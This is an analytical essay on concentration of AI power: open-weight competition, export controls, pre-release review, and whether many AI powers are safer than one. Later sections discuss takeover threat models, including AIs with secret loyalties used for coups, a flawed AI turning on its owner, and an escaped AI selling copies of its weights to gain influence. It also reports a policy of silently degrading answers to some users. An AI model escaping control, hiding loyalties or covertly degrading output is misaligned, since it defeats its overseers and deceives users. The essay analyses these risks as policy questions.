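Open-weight models are now the main way frontier abilities leave their owners' control. The October 2025 estimate mentioned earlier put them about three months behind the best closed models. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, was about five points below the best closed model on a combined index of tests, according to Taboga. In July Kimi K3 came third on that index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place.

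Such comparisons use only models already on sale, so they probably understate the gap. A developer may have been using a stronger model internally for weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve to answer a competitor's release, but Taboga found no public evidence for this.

Taboga compared how stock markets reacted to K3 and to DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that had startled investors 18 months earlier.

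| | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens of output | $2.19 | $15 |
| Price of a leading closed model | $60 (OpenAI's o1-preview) | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Change in the S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Change in Nvidia's shares | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Change in MiniMax's shares | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Change in Zhipu's shares | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

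R1 seemed to show that a developer could build and run a very good model with far less compute, so investors sold shares in chipmakers. Running the full set of tests on K3 cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 was the slowest of the six models Taboga compared. Investors apparently saw it as one more strong competitor at the usual price, and they mostly sold shares in other Chinese developers that had little to sell besides models. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses elsewhere, fell only about 1%.

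This suggests that giving away a strong model can reduce the number of developers as well as increase it. Users get an alternative, but a small developer may lose the income it needs to train its next model, while a conglomerate can do without that income for a while. The evidence is weak, though, because Taboga looked at changes over only a few days and did not try to separate the models' effects from those of other events. Companies were also reporting their earnings, and in July 2026 the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating again.

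Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough computers to serve them all. Taboga concludes that customers mostly buy a complete service, which includes software tools, reliable computers, support and someone to hold responsible, and that open weights supply only one part of it. The other parts are what Teece calls complementary assets, and the large American companies have most of them.

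Developers have still moved to other models quickly where switching is easy. OpenRouter is a marketplace that sends customers' requests to many models. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of its traffic in January 2026 and 23% by July. Their share fell even though their traffic nearly tripled, because total traffic grew almost eightfold.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because many of them use it so that they can switch between models. Counting tokens instead of revenue also makes cheap models look more important. Moonshot's sales were running at about $300 million a year in June 2026, compared with about $65 billion a year for Anthropic in July.

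American companies are among those switching. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on a Kimi model. Taboga cites a developer who estimated that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

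How much independence these companies gain depends on what they bought. Cursor has its own modified copy of the weights, which Moonshot can't take back. A company that sends its requests to DeepSeek's servers has only replaced an American supplier with a Chinese one. Even Cursor will need another developer to release good weights unless it trains its next model from scratch. Chinese developers might stop releasing them, as Alibaba already has with some of its strongest models. Several Western governments have also restricted or considered restricting Chinese AI.

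### Does AI favour central control?

Some writers think AI will concentrate power however widely companies sell it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that dictatorships did badly in the twentieth century partly because nobody could process all of a country's information in one place. Democracies and markets left decisions to the people who had the information. Harari thought AI might reverse this advantage, because it can process enormous amounts of information centrally and learns better from more data.

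The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the standard reply in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle this afternoon, and it goes out of date before it reaches a central planner. AI would help the planner collect it faster, but if businesses have AI too, they will also change their plans faster, and the planner will have more to keep up with.

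This reply works only if the businesses control their own AI. If they all rented it from one company that could see their requests, that company would learn which machine was idle when the factory's manager asked the model what to do about it. Contracts and privacy law may forbid the company to use this information, but the company would still have it, whereas Hayek's planner never did. So the choice between selling hosted access and selling the weights affects who has the knowledge as well as who can switch off the model.

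Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a small group could seize power more easily if AI systems that obeyed only that group could do their work. Similarly, a chief executive might no longer need the agreement of a large staff.

Large organisations can buy the same AI as small groups and run more of it. AI does give small groups abilities that used to require large organisations, and a firm of ten people can now produce software that once needed a hundred. But if each copy of a model does one person's work, a company with compute for a million copies gains the equivalent of a million workers, while the small firm might gain a few hundred.

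Selling weights also spreads power among organisations while concentrating it within them. A government that rents its AI from several companies can't be sure they will all go along with an illegal order, and any of them could close its account. If the government holds the weights, no supplier can cut off its access. This makes it more independent of foreign powers and AI companies, but its citizens lose one of the checks on it.

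## How can governments prevent or compel the sale?

Larch may not get to decide whether to sell. In a 2008 objection quoted in "Total Tech Wars", Hanson's post in his collected debate with Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman expected any American or Chinese president who understood the issues to nationalise a company with a large enough lead in brain emulations. Shulman thought a state with such a lead could staff its projects with emulations of loyal nationalists who monitored one another, and use them to disarm the world's dictatorships. If owners could control emulations well enough to get rich from their work, a government could control them well enough to create a singleton.

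Hanson replied that governments have wasted a lot of money trying to win technology races. They misjudge which races they can win, and they overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting others lead. For example, the Japanese government spent about $400 million on its Fifth Generation project over a decade from 1982, trying to lead the world in computers for AI, with little commercial success. The Manhattan Project is a harder case for Hanson, since the United States did build the first atomic bomb. But the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own only four years later.

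Hanson was arguing against nationalisation, but his point makes Shulman's prediction about what presidents would do more plausible, because governments are more likely to take over a company like Larch if they overestimate the value of being first. An American president would still need legal authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

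Nationalisation tends to produce one AI power in each country that tries it. If the United States and China both nationalised their AI developers, the world would have at least two. So far the American government has not taken over any AI developer, but in 2026 it began to influence what developers sell and to whom.

### Secrecy orders and export controls

The American patent office can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence or security agency asks it to. Britain has a similar law. Calvin and Leung report that secrecy orders covered 5,792 American applications in 2018, more than at any time since the Cold War. An order would stop Larch from licensing its procedure but not from using it, which makes a single AI power more likely. But orders apply only to inventions in patent applications, so Larch could avoid one by not applying. The risk of an order is one more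 reason to keep a training method as a trade secret.

Export controls can apply to trade secrets because they cover the transfer of technical information abroad, whether or not it is patented. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first American rule on exporting model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exemptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

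The rule would have missed much of what it was meant to control. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below its threshold, judging by the training figures in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The rule also covered only weights, so a foreign developer that had licensed Larch's procedure could have trained an equally good model in its own country.

Export controls returned in June 2026, this time on particular models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable on 12 June. This forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from public use, so American customers lost access because of an export rule. The episode showed that a government can interrupt hosted access as easily as the seller can, although Anthropic was selling a newer version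 of Fable to the public by the autumn.

Suppose two of Larch's five rivals are foreign and Larch's government forbids it to sell them the procedure. Larch loses $600 million a year in fees. The three domestic rivals still buy, so four companies in one country have the procedure. Each foreign rival still pays $1 billion a year more for training than it would with the procedure, which gives it a strong reason to rediscover or steal it. Export controls therefore tend to produce a few AI powers, concentrated in the country that imposes the controls and its allies.

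China restricted the export of an algorithm more directly in 2020, when it added personalised recommendation technology, such as the system that chooses videos for TikTok's users, to the list of exports that need government approval. Four years later, a US law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business or see the app banned, but China could block the sale. In a deal completed in January 2026, ByteDance licensed the algorithm to a new company with mostly non-Chinese owners, which retrains it on American users' data. A recommendation system is much less important than a frontier model, but the case suggests that two governments that cannot agree on a sale may both accept a licence.

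### Approval before release

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a draft executive order that President Trump planned to sign in May 2026. The order would have let developers volunteer their most capable models for government review up to 90 days before release. Classified tests led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, would have determined which models qualified. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, reportedly after the investor David Sacks warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Lawfare reports that twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the period to 30 days. Both versions stated that they created no mandatory licence.

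Within weeks the review was hard to distinguish from a requirement for government approval. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress argues that after the export controls on Anthropic, no developer could regard such a request as voluntary. A White House official denied that the White House approved companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story.

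Later reporting supports the critics. In December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which he didn't name. The government finished its review framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore couldn't tell which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. Just Security also argued that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that Congress had not authorised.

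Reviewing releases gives officials some control over who gets AI first. Under the draft order, they could help choose "trusted partners" for early access, and Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged that this would let the government favor some organizations over others. They still thought the review was worthwhile, because the partners could fix security flaws before attackers had the model.

A review that delays a sale can also help the developer. If the developer uses its model during the wait, it extends its lead over its customers, as with Anthropic's own pauses. To prevent this, a government has to restrict the developer's own use of the model as well as its sales.

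Of three major bills in Congress, one would clearly do so. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan, would rely on outside evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards.
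- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve.

None of these bills was law on 4 December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that by mid-September the full House had not voted on any of the eleven AI bills its committees had approved. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, they would improve about fifteenfold in that time. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised the draft because it would arguably make it harder than it is now to block a dangerous release.

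All three bills in Congress are about models, so Larch could probably still license its procedure without approval. Requiring approval for models tends to lead to a few AI powers, because a large company can afford lawyers, evaluators and a month without sales more easily than a start-up can. A careful regulator would also be slowest to approve open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

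### Limits on buying foreign models

A government can also try to stop its own companies from using foreign AI. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compared these models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to provide about $5 billion to replace it.

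IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take six months.

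The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. Carriers bought equipment from Huawei, so a government could block the purchases. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so a ban on purchases wouldn't stop this use. Airbnb runs its copies of Alibaba's models on servers in the United States, and Alibaba can't switch them off. Banning use of the models would cost the Chinese developers little income. To enforce such a ban, officials would first have to find out which companies were running the models, and the chairmen acknowledged that much of this use is hard to track.

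Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the chairmen recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted the United States to develop open-weight models that could compete on price. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

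These two policies would have opposite effects on who holds power. A ban alone would push companies like Airbnb back to hosted access from a few American suppliers. If they could replace Qwen with an equally good American open-weight model, they would keep their independence, but somebody would have to pay to train that model.

### The cryptography findings

A government's interest in keeping AI discoveries secret became public in December 2026, when the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei reported that Google had made similar but lesser progress, and that some intelligence officials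 feared China would steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies had paused. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency disputed accounts of the request.

The companies confirmed the discoveries but not the request. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

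American companies will withhold an important discovery from their customers and share it with their government, whether or not the government can force them to. But two companies found weaknesses in encryption independently, and others may find them too. The companies endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy mainly gives people time to replace the vulnerable encryption, which Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do in their own systems by mid-2027.

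Secrecy would be harder to justify for Larch's procedure than for the cryptography findings. An attack on old encryption loses most of its value once everyone has switched to new encryption, so the secrecy can eventually end. A better training method has no similar point at which it stops being valuable, and keeping it secret would deprive other developers of something useful. If the government treated the procedure like the cryptography findings, only Larch, the government and any company that discovered it independently would have it. That would tend to produce one AI power, or a few if others made the same discovery.

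### Making an owner share

Governments also have powers that can spread an invention against its owner's wishes. Most of these powers were designed for patents, but AI developers mostly rely on secrecy.

| Power | Patented method | Secret method | Weights | Tends towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government use with payment | Yes | No | Can't force the owner to hand them over | One, the government |
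| Compulsory patent licence | Yes | No | No | Many |
| Antitrust remedy | Yes | Yes, if the owner broke the law | Probably, if the owner broke the law | Many |
| Patent pool | Yes | Only if the owner agrees | Only if the owner agrees | A few, or many if newcomers can join |

The US government can use a patented invention without the owner's permission. Calvin and Leung cite a 2015 decision in which an American court held that the owner can't stop the government and can only claim payment at the market rate. Contractors working for the government can use the invention on the same terms. If Larch had patented its procedure, the government could train its own models with it, or have a defence company do so, while Larch's commercial rivals would still need a licence.

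A compulsory licence can extend that right to competitors. World trade rules let a government authorise other companies to use a patented invention, usually after they have tried to negotiate with the owner, who must receive adequate payment. The effect depends heavily on the price. If the government made Larch charge its five rivals $100 million a year each instead of $300 million, Larch would lose $1 billion a year that it could have spent on research. If the government set the price at $900 million, the rivals would gain little from the licence.

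Even a free patent licence may not be enough. In October 2020 the drug company Moderna promised not to enforce its patents on Covid vaccines during the pandemic, but it did not teach other manufacturers how to make its vaccine. Afrigen, a South African company working with the World Health Organization, had to work out much of the process from public information and made its first laboratory batches in early 2022. A developer with only Larch's patent might have the same trouble.

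Congress could also pass a law that requires companies to license their trade secrets. American pesticide law already does something similar. A company that wants to sell a copy of an approved pesticide can rely on the safety data that the first company gave the government if it pays that company, and an arbitrator sets the amount if the two can't agree. When Monsanto challenged the system, the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for taking them. But it largely upheld the rules for companies that knew the terms when they submitted their data. Congress might similarly require developers to license their secrets as a condition of approval for an AI model. However, the pesticide company never has to show its rival the data, while an AI developer would have to reveal a training method for a rival to use it.

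Antitrust law is the strongest existing way for governments to make a company share a secret. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give rivals the confidential information their server software needed to work with Windows. Microsoft at first asked for 2.98% of a rival's product revenue. In October 2007, after losing in court, it cut the price to a one-time fee of €10,000, and the Commission later fined it €899 million for overcharging. An American judge went further in 2025 and ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some data about users' searches with qualified competitors. A court that can order a company to hand over such data could probably also order it to hand over a model's weights.

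But a court must first find a violation. Having the best algorithm isn't illegal, and American courts rarely require a company to help its competitors. Cases are also slow. The government sued Google in October 2020 and waited almost five years for the order. After a delay that long, a similar order against Larch would give its rivals a method that nobody used any more. A settlement can come sooner if the company wants to avoid something worse, as Bell did in 1956. Even then, rivals without their own compute would depend on the companies that had it.

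Governments have sometimes pushed owners to license their inventions to one another. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, patent disputes between the Wright and Curtiss companies were holding up aircraft production. Congress had provided money to buy or seize the patents, and the manufacturers formed a pool under that threat. Any member could use all the patents for a fee that started at $200 an aircraft, and new manufacturers could join. Larch and its five rivals could form a similar pool and include their secret methods by contract. Calvin and Leung warn that antitrust authorities would object to too much coordination of this kind. If the six companies kept newcomers out, they would share each advance among themselves and leave everyone else further behind.

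## Is a world of many AI powers safer than a world of one?

If Larch and its five rivals pooled their methods, six companies would have AI of about the same quality, and none could easily dominate the rest. Writers disagree about whether that is reassuring or alarming, because some mostly fear what a lone owner would do with its power, while others mostly fear accidents, misuse and conflict among several owners. Selling algorithms reduces some of these dangers and increases others.

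### Rivals as a check on one another

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes a minor example of an owner's power in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that could make its AI give worse answers, without telling the user, to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Researchers objected and the company reversed the policy. The policy itself bothered Konwinski less than Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to adopt it. But Anthropic's critics could turn to its competitors, and a company with no competitors would have had less reason to back down.

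Konwinski also argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, where many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. The essay proposes a research commons with enough compute for outsiders to work on frontier AI, though the commons would have a smaller budget than the largest companies. The comparison with aviation works only for mistakes that people survive, since crashes killed hundreds of people but others could learn from them and change the rules. If an AI failure could kill everyone, outside researchers would have to find the flaw before it happened.

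A single AI power poses dangers even if its technology works perfectly. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post associated with the Foresight Institute, warns that such a power could permanently impose its values on everyone, and that the contest to run it would favour ruthless people. Rival states might also attack to prevent a takeover, so a credible attempt could start a war. Hanson raised a similar concern with Yudkowsky in 2008. He agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose which kind, but he feared the war that creating one might require.

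Davidson and colleagues worry that a small group could stage a coup using AI workers that obey only that group, AI systems with secret loyalties, or AI capabilities that nobody else can use. They recommend that developers share their best systems with several parties and that governments buy from several independent suppliers.

Selling deals well with exclusive access but does nothing about loyal AI workers, because each buyer can train its AI to obey only its own leaders. It could make secret loyalties worse, since a loyalty hidden in Larch's model would reach every customer that bought the weights or rented access. Buyers that learned the method and trained their own models would mostly avoid that problem.

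Even researchers worried about coups are unsure how strongly that risk favors many AI powers over one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* says it is very unclear whether merging Western efforts would be good, but offers a tentative guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that high safety standards may be harder to maintain with many developers.

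### Would AIs respect human property?

A peaceful world with many AI powers depends on their trading under common laws, as companies do now. Yudkowsky doubted this would work for AIs. He thought human economies rely on instincts for cooperating in groups, and that an economy of truly selfish beings would collapse or spend vastly more on policing itself.

Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that economists understand well how selfish agents cooperate. Their simplest models already assume selfish agents, so an economist usually can't tell whether the agents in a model are people or AIs. Hanson expected an economy of selfish AIs to need somewhat more policing, but not vastly more. AIs might even trust one another more easily than people do, because they could let others inspect their minds to prove they meant to keep a promise. He added that an AI might have deceived itself earlier,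 so inspectors would also need a record of how it came to its beliefs.

However, Hanson also says these models usually assume that every deal is perfectly enforced. That is a large assumption if the strongest parties to the deals are AIs and the police are human. One reader of the post doubted that people could rely on their old property rights to survive long-term among far more capable beings.

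In Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says he thinks property rights could protect humans in a world of many AIs. Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, would let AIs with lasting goals own property and charge for their work. Humans might eventually do no useful work and live on income from land and shares. Assadi compares them to the people of Alaska, whose property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states have the votes to amend the constitution and take it, but then every state would have to worry that its own property could be taken next.

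Suppose there are three generations of AI, and the oldest is falling behind. If the newer ones seize human property because humans are no longer useful, the oldest can expect the same treatment, so it has a reason to object. Filan answered that the AIs could protect every owner that still does useful work. Assadi replied that each AI would expect to become obsolete one day and would want its savings to be safe. But an AI would have less reason to fear obsolescence if developers could keep upgrading it, which Filan thought would be easier than upgrading a person.

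Filan's view has some historical support. British settlers in Australia took Aboriginal land while respecting one another's farms, and their own property system survived. Assadi's argument also requires many AIs, or groups of AIs, with different interests, because a single AI would have no reason to fear that its own property would be taken next.

### What rivalry costs

Yudkowsky called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". In his 2008 post *Singletons Rule OK*, he argued that if many powers can physically attack one another, all of them must spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence. He also argued that if nobody enforces property rights in space, they will race to seize it, and those that put everything into expansion will outgrow those that spend something on living well. Hanson's own model predicts such a race, and Bostrom listed avoiding one among the advantages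 of a singleton.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a world can abolish slavery only if something stops people from keeping slaves. A future criminal might torture vast numbers of digital minds on a private computer. One commenter suggested that a hundred well-armed neighbours could threaten to destroy the computer, but Yudkowsky asked how they would know what was happening inside it.

Another commenter preferred warring powers and many deaths to any singleton, because a tyrant would eventually capture it and freedom could never return. Yudkowsky replied that power corrupts humans, but designers need not give an AI that weakness. He admitted that trusting the humans who set it up was harder. A third commenter observed that a singleton can dissolve itself, while nobody can recall a wave of colonisers once it has spread. However, a tyrant who had captured a singleton would not want to dissolve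 it.

If no AI could pull far ahead, Yudkowsky would have settled for emulated humans living under a constitution controlled by majority vote. Bostrom's definition of a singleton also covers that arrangement. Many AI companies could therefore exist inside a singleton if a common authority could enforce its rules on all of them. Such a world might also satisfy much of what Hanson wanted.

In his paper on openness, Bostrom was more worried about technologies that favour attackers. If making a deadly microbe becomes cheap while protection stays expensive, the chance that somebody releases one grows with the number of people who can make it. Suppose each owner of such a capability has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The yearly risk is then about 0.6% with six owners and about 63% with a thousand. This is a much better argument against selling to everyone than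 against having six powers instead of one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes several levels of release for models, with more openness only where testing has shown it is safe.

Other people's AIs might restrain a dangerous one, but Bostrom didn't want to rely on this. He noted that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. AIs built with the same methods may also share the same flaw. If each of six AIs has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it turn on its owner, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all six turn is one in a million, but the chance that at least one does is 47%. If the flaw instead comes from a procedure that Larch sold to everyone, there is a 10% chance that all six turn and a 90% chance that none does.

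Having a variety of AIs is safer if the sound ones can stop a bad one, and more dangerous if one bad AI is enough to cause serious harm. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that a single AI with a reason to seize power could destabilise the whole system. The paper proves a result for one AI facing humanity, but not for several AIs.

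### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a small mathematical model to work out how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

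A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But each of *n* equal teams already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and reducing safety makes those wins riskier, which loses the team *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and five teams each choose one fifth.

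If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to be just reckless enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level is then its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
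|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In the table, the danger is always higher when teams know something about capability than when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. Adding teams also raises the danger in the table, but it doesn't under all settings. When capability matters much more than risk-taking, with *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the effect depends on what teams know. If they know only their own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the danger from 3% to about 1.3%, since only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. If everyone's capability is public, adding those three teams raises the danger from about 10% to 22%, because the runner-up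 is usually closer to the leader.

The paper doesn't model licensing, but its formula for public capabilities suggests what a sale would do. Suppose Larch leads by 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, so it chooses a safety level of 0.5. It then sells its procedure, and its lead shrinks to 0.2. Its safety level falls to 0.25 if enmity stays the same, but remains at 0.5 if the sale halves enmity to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues thought that sharing discoveries could reduce enmity by building trust.

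How Larch charges for the licence therefore affects safety. A fixed fee makes Larch's rivals stronger and gives Larch no further interest in their success. With a royalty, Larch keeps more of its lead and earns more when its rivals do well, so both terms in the formula move towards safety. In this model, then, the safest way to sell also leaves power less evenly spread.

The percentages are not forecasts, and the model leaves out most of what worries people who favor a world of many powers. It counts any AI that works as a success, even if its owner is a tyrant. It also ends with the first AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that catastrophes could happen long afterwards, including deliberate misuse of an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. The model is good evidence that close races can reduce safety, but it can't show that a single power would be safer overall.

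### Selling now and stopping later

In his paper on openness, Bostrom reached different conclusions for different periods. In the near term, he thought almost any kind of openness was desirable because it lets more people use existing methods cheaply. He expected the economic benefits to outweigh harms such as job losses and new military uses. Selling algorithms has some of the same benefits, although customers have to pay.

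His main worry was the period just before superintelligence. Suppose developers need another six months after building the rest of an AI to finish the work of controlling it. A team with a year's lead can stop to do that work, but a team with a three-month lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if safety makes an AI run a hundred times slower. Anthropic's six-week training delay in late 2026 was manageable, but a six-month delay might have erased any lead it had.

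A developer might try to get the benefits of both periods by sharing at first and stopping when the technology becomes dangerous. Bostrom saw that this would defeat one purpose of sharing, since nobody can count on a promise that the developer is free to withdraw. OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft had this weakness, because they excluded AGI. A long contract that covers future discoveries would be more credible, but it would remove the seller's option to stop.

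Bostrom viewed openness about safety methods much more favourably. If Larch gave those methods away and charged for everything else, its rivals could become safer without catching up in capability. He also suggested that competing developers own shares in one another, so that each would gain from the others' success. Google already owns part of Anthropic. But such holdings also make rivals less independent, and therefore less useful as checks on one another.

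### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans might lose control of a world with many AI powers even if no AI or company tried to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI did this work, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted.

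Competition would push them in that direction. Suppose one of Larch's customers has a person check every important decision and another lets its AI decide alone. If the AI's decisions are good enough, the second company is faster and has lower costs, so investors prefer it. A country that keeps humans in charge of its defences may also fear falling behind one that doesn't. The final result could come about without anyone wanting it. Selling the best algorithms widely would speed this up by giving every competitor the means to replace people.

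Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and depend little on their citizens' taxes. Norway is an encouraging exception, since it has remained democratic through half a century of large oil revenues. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to serve as officials and soldiers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show societies heading for disaster with hardly any opposition. People who expect to lose their jobs or political influence may organise, strike or vote for restrictions, and they could start well before the AI they fear exists. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they expected companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and thought AI might make it harder for people to coordinate. Jedlička is right that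 the possibility of resistance leaves the outcome open, but opposition in one country would not remove the pressure from other countries that had automated more.

A single world power could remove that pressure, because it would have no competitors. But it would also need its citizens even less, so the pressure is a better argument for limiting competition than for having a single power. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that a few dominant AI companies could harm a country by refusing to serve it, in effect calling a national strike, and recommends strong competition policy. Yet Carvalho acknowledges that two other dangers in the essay don't depend on whether AI companies face competition: elites may stop needing ordinary people, and people may stop learning skills that AI has made unprofitable.

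### An AI with itself to sell

In a world with many AI powers, an AI that escaped from its owner might find buyers for a copy of itself. Xu and Shulman started from a sensible objection to stories about escaped AIs, that the company would have between a hundred and a million times the AI's resources. They compared this to an employee trying to catch up with a hedge fund, which would take 13 years even if the gap halved every year.

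They answered that the AI could sell a copy of its weights and use the proceeds to gain influence. If investors had correctly foreseen how much of the economy would depend on such models, the market for them would be a substantial part of the world's wealth, and the AI could gain a share of that wealth through the sale.

How much an escaped AI could earn depends on what its buyers already have. If Larch and its five rivals all own equally good models, one that escapes from Larch has little to offer the rivals, but they might pay a great deal for its help if Larch is far ahead and refuses to sell. Wide legal sale would therefore reduce what an escaped AI could earn, as long as the seller included its best models. An escaped AI would also have few commercial buyers if its developer were a monopolist with no competitors left, though a hostile government might still want a copy. The most dangerous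 arrangement is one leader with several rich rivals that can't legally buy its best models.

Xu and Shulman listed legal enforcement and distrust of the AI among the things that would lower the price. Courts could be fairly effective against a company that sold a service based on stolen weights, since copied weights are fairly easy to recognise. Cloud companies could refuse to run the service, and other businesses might not risk buying it. Enforcement would be much weaker against a company that secretly used the weights for its own research, or one in a country that welcomed the theft. A large legal market might also make stolen copies easier to hide unless sellers recorded every licensed copy.

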